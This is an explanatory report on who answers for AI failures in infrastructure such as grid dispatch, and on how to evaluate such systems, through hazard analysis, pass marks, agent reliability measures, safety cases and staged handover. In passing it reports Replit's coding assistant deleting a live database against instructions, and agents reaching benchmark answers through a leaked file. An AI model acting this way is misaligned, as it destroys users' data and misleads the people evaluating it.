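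North American grid rules already assign responsibility for some infrastructure decisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid. Its standard TOP-001 requires each transmission operator, a registered organisation, to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from the staff responsible for real-time operation, and its standard PER-003 requires those staff to be certified. The rules allow automatic action, but a person has to issue any operating instruction, even one that software recommends. If the result breaks a standard, the organisation answers for it, whatever software it used.

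### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument for this view, which has five premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator control, because it describes what the machine will do. The operator therefore answers for the result, unless the machine departs from the manual, in which case the manufacturer does.
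3. A learning machine changes its own rules in service, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it has better information than a person or works too fast.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

It follows that machines will do a growing amount of harm for which nobody can justly take the blame.

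In one of Matthias's examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had adapted to the building. They also learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias considers the reply that the lifts are at least statistically predictable, for instance that 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance. He rejects it because such a figure doesn't rule out errors or establish who is responsible for them. The grid company's test score has the same limitations.

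The premise that a system keeps learning in service doesn't hold for all infrastructure. If a developer trains a model and then freezes it, engineers can rerun it on the evening's data and reproduce the bad order. They still might not have foreseen that order, so freezing the model weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

The premise about control is easier to attack. The managers controlled whether the software could act, how much it could order and how much reserve backed it up, even though they didn't control that evening's order. If they knew that it made an error every few days and let it act anyway, they can answer for that choice without having predicted any particular error. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He adds that a safe alternative may not exist, but one does for control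 energy, since the dispatchers used to place the orders themselves.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the problem Matthias described, which they call the culpability gap, is only one of several. The outage leaves such a gap if the vendor, the weather data supplier and the grid company each made a small mistake and each has a good excuse.

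They add a moral accountability gap, in which people can't explain their own actions to one another. The dispatcher on duty may not be able to tell a colleague why the order was too small. A public accountability gap exists when a public body can't explain itself to citizens. If the grid company is publicly owned, and its vendor treats the model as a trade secret, a parliamentary committee may never find out what happened. The active responsibility gap comes before any accident. The vendor's engineers may work hard to reduce forecast error without seeing it as their job to ask what happens to customers when the reserve runs out.

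Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no one seems to be at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single fix will work. Software that explains its orders would help the dispatcher, but it wouldn't give the committee access to the vendor's records. A contract could secure that access, but it wouldn't make the engineers think about customers.

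### Whether the gap is real

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning this way: people are responsible for harm we can trace to them, and when we can't trace it to anyone, nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. He may be right about blame, but the customers who lost power also want an explanation, and perhaps compensation, and they can reasonably ask for both even if nobody did wrong.

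According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but doesn't think they matter much. People usually worry that those who can't be blamed will stop taking care. Königs replies that a negligent or reckless manufacturer is still blameworthy, however autonomous its machine, so a gap can arise only where everyone was careful.

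Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody can consistently accept that such gaps exist and not mind them. That seems to settle the question by word choice alone. His better objection is that the makers of a truly autonomous machine have no say in what it decides, so telling them to take more care is pointless. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will. Software that orders control energy has no such autonomy, and engineers can test it and limit how much it orders.

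A more serious problem is that Königs's reply assumes we know what taking care involves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges that occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but nobody has yet settled how many stress tests a careful company would run on a learned dispatch model. After an outage, it could therefore be very hard to show that a company ran too few.

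Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that no one is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, which someone has to decide before the machine starts work.

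Kiener goes furthest, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves too many people responsible. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong and don't deserve blame. His example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and how he tried to prevent it.

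By this standard, the software engineers, the testers, the managers and possibly the dispatcher all have to answer for the outage. Kiener's account is the most useful of these for an operator because it doesn't require anyone to prove fault before the customers get an explanation. In practice, though, each of these people can refer the customers to another. The company can prevent this by naming, before the software goes live, the person who must answer first.

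### Blaming the nearest person

When nobody has assigned responsibility, it often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

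Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. The backup pipes were also useless, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators could not read the water level in the steam generators directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

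A newspaper headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers who built a misleading control room and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

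Giving a person a veto over software can create a crumple zone when that person doesn't have time to check the software's orders. If the software sends an order every five minutes, a dispatcher sees 96 orders in an eight-hour shift. If she needs ten minutes to check one properly, she can check only half of them, even with no other work. Yet the company's procedures may say that she approved every order she didn't cancel, which leaves her to blame for errors she had no time to find.

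Some operators who take the blame did have control. The Uber test driver, the only person prosecutors charged over the crash in Tempe, could have prevented it by watching the road. Investigators judging such cases have to ask what the operator could have seen and done in the time available, and then ask the same about the people who designed the job.

### Whether refusing a safer machine is culpable

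This section has so far covered only who answers for the machine's failures. A defender of automation can object that people who refuse a safer machine must also answer for the harm it would have prevented.

If switching errors by dispatchers injure ten people a year and software would reduce this to four, a company that refuses the software allows six more injuries a year. Being able to identify who is to blame for the ten would be a poor excuse for refusing it.

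Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this reasoning is too simple because it is based only on the total and leaves out the rights of the people harmed. Software could repeatedly disconnect the same village to reduce a region's total outages by 40%. Simpson and Müller, who favour accepting some gaps, would also object, because they hold that society must minimise the risk to each person as well as reduce the total risk.

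The number of people who get compensation can fall as well. Suppose eight of the ten injuries under the old system involved negligence that a court would recognise, and the software's four injuries involve no negligence by anyone. If the law compensates only victims of negligence, the number of injured people who get nothing rises from two to four, even though the software is much safer. This is a good reason to change who pays, but not to accept six more injuries a year.

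The argument therefore holds where the evidence of safety is strong and covers the harm that matters. Waymo's record on injury crashes probably meets that standard. If San Francisco had banned robotaxis after the blackout, the officials responsible would have had to answer for the resulting injuries.

Very few infrastructure systems have a comparable record. An operator would not be at fault for refusing to let a dispatch model act alone after it had failed a stress test, but might be for refusing even to test one if the old method was causing harm that a better one could prevent. The operator can also choose something between refusal and full authority, such as software that only advises, which may provide much of the benefit.

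Even where refusing the machine would be wrong, the company that adopts it still has to answer for the four people it injures, because sparing six others doesn't cancel the claims of those four.

### How the law divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals mainly with the duty to see the task done well. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service. A forecast that only helps a trader buy power cheaply would probably not qualify.

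The Act permits fully automated operation but divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A good test score helps the provider comply with Article 15 but does not fulfil any of the deployer's duties.

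An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. Regulators will then be able to fine companies that break them, but injured people will have to seek compensation under other laws.

One of those laws is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Some of the four people in the switching example could therefore win compensation even though nobody was negligent. However, one bad decision by a machine that is usually right may not be enough to prove a defect. The directive covers only certain losses of private individuals, such as injury and damage to personal property. A factory that lost a day's production in a blackout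 would have to rely on its contracts or on other law.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must be made responsible for a car before it can legally drive itself in Great Britain. This authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. She must still take over when the car gives her a proper warning, so her protection depends on how much time the warning gives her. The Act's safety principles must aim for a demanding standard, at least that of a careful and competent human driver. As of 2025, the government aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

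If no law has already assigned responsibility, a court may have to divide the blame afterwards, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, using its Autopilot driver assistance. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

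In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible, so they didn't hold him solely responsible, although he was plainly at fault.

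In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

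Others have joined the dispute because the verdict could affect products in general. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse it or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the jury's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that such awards encourage companies to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

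The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla was still appealing it in November 2026. If the appeal succeeds, vendors will find it easier to argue that an inattentive operator alone is to blame. If it fails, vendors that rely on human attention will have more reason to check whether people can provide it. A grid company shouldn't wait for the outcome, because someone needs a clear duty to check its software from the first day.

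## Choosing evaluation criteria from the hazards

A company with a duty to check its software may choose criteria that its existing data can measure, and leave serious hazards untested. A grid company with ten years of demand records can easily score a forecast, so it uses forecast error as its criterion. It may have no records of software switching on a line while a crew was repairing it, so nobody tests whether the software could do that.

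The company can instead start by listing what must not happen. It then works out how the software could contribute to those outcomes and designs a test, simulating the data if it has none.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is one method for doing this. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, identify unsafe commands, and explain why someone or something might give them.

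### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Analysts using older methods usually examine how each part could fail and how likely that is. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars would not start after a ferry crossing in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device would have passed any test in a car park, but it disabled the cars when the ferry moved them. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

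*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, therefore separate safety from reliability. Dispatch software that always finds the cheapest dispatch is still dangerous if its map of the grid is outdated. Unreliable software may also be harmless, for example if it crashes every morning but returns control to the staff.

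### Losses and hazards for a grid planner

A regional grid company might want to use an AI planner. Every five minutes, the planner would propose how much each generator should produce and which circuit breakers to open or close. A dispatcher would approve or reject each proposal.

In STPA, a loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The company, its customers and the regulator agree on three:

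- L-1: Someone dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: Customers lose power.
- L-3: Equipment suffers damage.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The planner's analysts find four:

- H-1: A line or transformer carries more than its limit (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-2: The grid could not lose one more line without overloading others (L-2, L-3).
- H-3: A line is live while a crew is working on it (L-1).
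- H-4: Generators cannot meet demand (L-2).

Storms aren't on the list because the company can't control the weather, but it can avoid running the grid in a state where a storm would cause a blackout. Forecast error isn't on the list either, because it is one possible cause of H-4, and Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against confusing causes with hazards. A company that measures only forecast error is therefore testing for one possible cause of one hazard.

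The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. H-1, for example, becomes "no line or transformer may carry more than its limit".

### Finding the unsafe commands

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024). Here the planner sends proposals to the dispatcher, who sends commands to the breakers and generators, and measurements come back.

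Each controller acts on the information it has about the grid, so the analysts check whether that includes everything its responsibilities require. To avoid switching on a line under repair, the planner needs current information on where the crews are working. In this company, crews phone the dispatcher when a job overruns, and the planner receives only the original repair schedule. The analysts can see this gap in the diagram before anyone trains a model.

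A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the planner | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | It doesn't propose reconnecting line 7, which is healthy, while a neighbouring line is overloaded | H-1 |
| Given when it shouldn't be | It proposes reconnecting line 7 while a crew is repairing it | H-3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It proposes disconnecting line 8 before line 7 is back in service | H-2 |
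| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops raising a local plant's output before the overload has cleared | H-1 |

Each example includes the circumstances, because reconnecting line 7 is normally safe. If a command were always unsafe, engineers would leave it out of the design.

### From causes to requirements

In the last step, the analysts ask why the planner might propose such a command. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors signalled a touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

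The planner could make a similar mistake. If a repair on line 7 is due to finish at 3 pm but overruns, the schedule will still show the line as available, and the planner could propose reconnecting it. The dispatcher might remember the crew's phone call, but she might also be handling another problem.

Crews must therefore report the end of a job directly to the control system, and a simple interlock must block any command to reconnect a line until they do. No test score would justify relying on the planner alone for this, because one wrong proposal could kill someone. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that analysts repeat the process after adding a control such as this interlock. The interlock creates its own hazard, because a healthy line stays out of service if a crew forgets to report.

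The analysis can miss causes, especially in the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for that step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and finding more causes on paper doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Analysts have also only recently started to apply STPA to advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

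### Tests and pass marks

The remaining hazards and causes give the company its criteria. The pass marks below are invented, and another grid would need different ones.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Limit violations under congestion | Run 5,000 simulated cases with heavily loaded lines | At most one case breaks a limit |
| Limit violations after losing a line | In 5,000 other cases, remove each line in turn and recalculate the flows | At most one case has an overload |
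| Worst-case loss | Search a simulator for the most damaging proposal and carry it out unchecked | It cuts off no more than 50 megawatts of demand |
| Calibrated confidence | Group proposals by the planner's stated probability of staying within limits | In every group, the true share is within 2 percentage points |
| Knowing when to abstain | Mix ordinary cases with missing readings, wrong breaker positions and unfamiliar grid layouts | It abstains in at least 99% of the faulty or unfamiliar cases and at most 2% of the ordinary ones |
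| Response time | Time every proposal under congestion, including any correction | 99.9% arrive within 30 seconds |
| Performance with dispatchers | Plant 30 bad proposals in simulated shifts | Dispatchers catch at least 27, and break fewer limits than they do without the planner |
| Recovery after failure | Switch the planner off at the worst moment of a simulated shift | Dispatchers bring every line within its limit in 15 minutes |

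Several pass marks have two parts so that a useless planner can't pass. A planner that always abstained, for example, would never propose anything dangerous. Calibration has a similar loophole. If 98% of proposals stay within limits, a planner can give every proposal 98% confidence and be perfectly calibrated without helping the dispatcher find the bad ones. The company should also check that bad proposals get lower confidence than good ones.

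If the planner breaks a limit in at most one of 5,000 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The company chose that rate by working backwards from the harm. Its grid is congested for about 250 hours a year, during which the planner makes 3,000 proposals. At 0.1%, three of them would break a limit. If a separate calculation checks every proposal and misses one bad one in 100, a bad proposal gets past it about once in 33 years, and the dispatcher may still catch it. This estimate doesn't hold if the check misses the same cases that the planner gets wrong, so the company has to test the two together.

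The drill gives weaker evidence, because catching 27 of 30 bad proposals is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73%.

On railways, an ordinary accuracy score can be far from a safety target. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train maker Alstom, compares the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the rates of dangerous failure that rail standards allow. The least strict safety level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest less than one per 100 million hours. A planner that makes 12 proposals an hour and gets 99% right makes an error about every eight hours. To meet even the least strict level, fewer than one in 12,000 of those errors could be dangerous.

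Al-Refai and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate whether AI agents are trustworthy in their survey, so the grid company has to publish its reasons along with its pass marks. It also has to repeat the tests after each update, because a retrained planner may have different capabilities and autonomy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a constraint that safeguards must match a system's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.

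### Why a weighted total can pick the wrong tool

A buyer with eight results per product will want to combine them. Suppose two planning tools reach the final round. Tool A cuts dispatch costs by 3% and breaks a limit in 2% of congested cases, while Tool B cuts costs by 1% and breaks a limit in 0.01% of them.

A common method is to score each criterion out of 100 and average the scores. Suppose Tool A gets 100 for savings and 98 for staying within limits, while Tool B gets 33 and 99.99. With equal weights, A wins by 99 to 66.5. B wins only if staying within limits gets more than 97% of the weight. A breaks limits 200 times as often as B, but their scores on that criterion differ by less than 2 points.

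With a hard limit of 0.1%, A fails and B passes, no matter how much A saves. The benchmark of learned dispatch methods by Liu, He and colleagues had the same weighting problem, since a model ranked first among the simplified-version methods even though it overloaded lines.

A weighted total might still work with better weights, but choosing them means putting a price on a violation. If dispatch costs €100 million a year, A saves €2 million more than B, but it would also propose about 60 violations a year, compared with 0.3 for B. The separate check would let through about 0.6 a year from A and almost none from B. Tool A is therefore the better buy if each violation that gets through costs less than about €3.35 million on average. This expected-loss calculation is correct if the prices are right, but the company may never have had such an event, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a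 factor of ten.

A hard limit can fail a tool with a violation rate of 0.11% and pass one with 0.09%, although the difference is barely detectable in a test. If the company sets too many strict limits, every product may fail, leaving the dispatchers' current method in place even if it would have failed too. The company should therefore run that method through the same tests.

Pareto ranking uses no weights. One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If tool C saves 0.8% and breaks a limit in 0.05% of congested cases, B dominates it and the buyer can drop C. But neither A nor B dominates the other, so Pareto ranking alone would not eliminate A. It also eliminates fewer tools as the number of criteria grows. If two tools had unrelated results on eight criteria, the chance that either beat the other on all eight would be less than 1%.

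The methods work best in sequence. The buyer first removes every tool that fails a hard limit, then the dominated ones, and then weighs costs and benefits among the rest. Single decisions can be made in a similar way. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the control-room tool GridOptions searches for a varied set of good options under several objectives and leaves the final choice to the operator.

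### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

The planner makes one proposal at a time. An AI agent could do a longer job, such as looking up line ratings, running a simulation and drafting a switching order. Developers usually report the share of such jobs that an agent completes.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), if each attempt is independent. To have a 99% chance, it would have to succeed on 99.87% of attempts.

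Two very different agents could also have the same 90% success rate. One might fail at random on any job, while the other might always fail on the same tenth of jobs and succeed on the rest. Both would be equally likely to fail at least one of eight jobs picked at random, but the company can find out in testing which jobs the second agent fails and give those to people.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve measures for distinguishing AI agents by their reliability. The measures fall under four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

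| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar steps in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for tasks it gets right |
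| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

For the consistency of outcomes, they ran each task five times and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and an even split would score 0. A high score can therefore mean consistent failure, so it is useful only alongside accuracy.

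The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years, and on GAIA reliability hardly improved. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools. But some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, and a dispatcher under pressure won't phrase every request the same way.

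Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Such a model could pass the planner's calibration test even though its confidence would be of limited help in deciding which answers to check.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability. Results also depended on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

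Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score also needs careful interpretation, because it multiplies the violation rate by the severity. The agent that ranked second for reliability broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and still had a safety score of 0.97. The most accurate agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks and scored 1.00 after rounding. None of the 15 agents would have met the grid company's limit of 0.1%, although they were tested on customer service and research tasks with different rules.

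Neither benchmark involves infrastructure, and the researchers used only one set of supporting software for each. Another AI model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The Princeton team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file that contained them and through copies online, and it closed these routes before the final version.

The researchers also argue that their measures could have given early warning of past failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. They matched the measures to the failures after the fact, which doesn't show that anyone would have acted on the warning. Their advice to demand more reliability as autonomy increases doesn't depend on that claim. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its jobs can still be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but it shouldn't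 switch lines alone.

### Safety cases

Even if the planner passes every test, someone still has to explain why the tests are relevant to the real grid. That explanation belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the planner is safe enough to propose dispatch for approval while no more than one line is out of service. Supporting claims would address each hazard, backed by test results and by reasons to think that the simulated cases resemble real operation. Anyone who doubts that the planner is safe can then say which step of the argument they reject.

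UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists topics the case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but the developer chooses the pass marks and must justify them. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to show whether the claims still hold. If the grid company claims that dispatchers catch 90% of bad proposals and they later catch only half, the safety case is no longer valid, even if nobody has been hurt.

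The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed the safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

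Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She proposes that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

A company can build this into the safety case by having a separate team list reasons why each claim might be false, which engineers call defeaters. An obvious defeater for the claim that dispatchers catch 90% of bad proposals is that they knew they were in a drill. The people who wrote the case then have to answer it with evidence or weaken the claim. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by the people who run the system, and wanted to call them "risk cases". Independent review is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the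 defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it too had failed in its role.

Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is hard to find, as Leveson complained in the same paper. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, but the industry changed much else at the same time. Leveson's own method lacks such evidence too, since the published comparisons count the causes analysts found, not the accidents prevented.

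Some of the protections that a hazard analysis can lead to have more direct evidence behind them. For example, Afrin and Ardakanian simulated a small network with and without a correction step, and the step removed every limit violation. The grid company should judge its hazard analysis and safety case by whether they lead to protections and tests like these, and shouldn't count the finished documents as evidence that the planner is safe.

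## Handing over in stages, with limits and a way back

A planner that has passed every test in its safety case still has not run the real grid. The grid company can let it do so gradually, in seven stages, extending its authority only after each stage has gone well.

| Stage | What the planner does | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Makes proposals for recorded days | Mistakes in past events, such as last winter's ice storm | What would have happened if staff had carried out a different proposal |
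| Simulation | Controls a computer model of the grid | The consequences of its own actions, including in rare combinations of faults | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Real hardware | Sends commands to real controllers connected to a simulated grid | Delays, lost messages and devices that respond unexpectedly | How dispatchers react on a busy shift |
| Shadow mode | Makes proposals from live data, which the company records but doesn't carry out | Missing readings, and conditions unlike the test data | How the grid responds to its actions |
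| Advice | Shows its proposals to dispatchers | Whether dispatchers understand the proposals and catch the bad ones | What the rejected proposals would have done |
| Bounded action | Acts alone within tight limits | How the real grid responds to small actions | How it responds to large ones |
| Wider action | Acts alone within looser limits | Effects that build up over many actions | How the planner handles an emergency that hasn't happened yet |

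### What shadow mode misses

Shadow mode can't show how the planner reacts to the effects of its own actions, because nobody carries out its proposals. Suppose the voltage in a town is low, and the planner proposes switching on a capacitor bank to raise it. Five minutes later the voltage is still low, so the planner proposes the same thing again, and the record looks sensible. In service, the capacitors might push the voltage slightly too high. The planner would then switch them off, find the voltage too low, switch them on again, and keep repeating the cycle. Only the real grid, or a simulator that responds to the planner's actions, could reveal this.

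Shadow mode also produces few difficult cases. The planner makes about 8,600 proposals a month, but only about 250 of them come when the grid is congested. By the rule of three, a clean record on 250 proposals is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.2%, and the company's limit is 0.1%. Supporting that limit would take a year without a violation. A month in shadow mode is more useful for checking whether live data resemble the simulated cases behind the company's estimate.

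When the planner and the dispatcher disagree in shadow mode, the planner may be right. So engineers have to calculate what each choice would have done, or ask experienced dispatchers to judge the choices without telling them which was the planner's.

### Examining AI agents like trainee controllers

Air traffic controllers already qualify in stages, passing exams on simulators before they handle real aircraft. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK's air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, puts AI agents through much the same exams.

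*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes a method in which agents can practise on about 30 exercises from the trainee controllers' five-month basic course before taking an exam. In the exam, each agent controls simulated traffic in three hidden 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches and writes a report on each run, and a certified assessor then grades four skills. An agent must be satisfactory at all four to pass. The exam leaves out communication with pilots and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

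Project Bluebird has examined two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes for all the aircraft together. Neither learned its decisions from data, so their results are weak evidence about agents that do.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
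| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades show what a narrow metric can miss. Aircraft in these exercises must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. According to the assessors' comments, both agents maintained this separation, so they would have scored perfectly on a count of violations. But NATS also teaches trainees to ensure separation, meaning the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. A controller who sends two aircraft towards each other, planning to turn one away in two minutes, doesn't meet this standard, because the radio could fail first. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to ensure separation, as well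 as one unsafe instruction.

Expert grading is also uncertain. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by trainees, the average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, well above chance but far from full agreement. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. Hawk's improvement may also be partly specific to the exam, because its developers revised Hawk using the assessors' detailed comments, and the second exam appears to have used the same three exercises.

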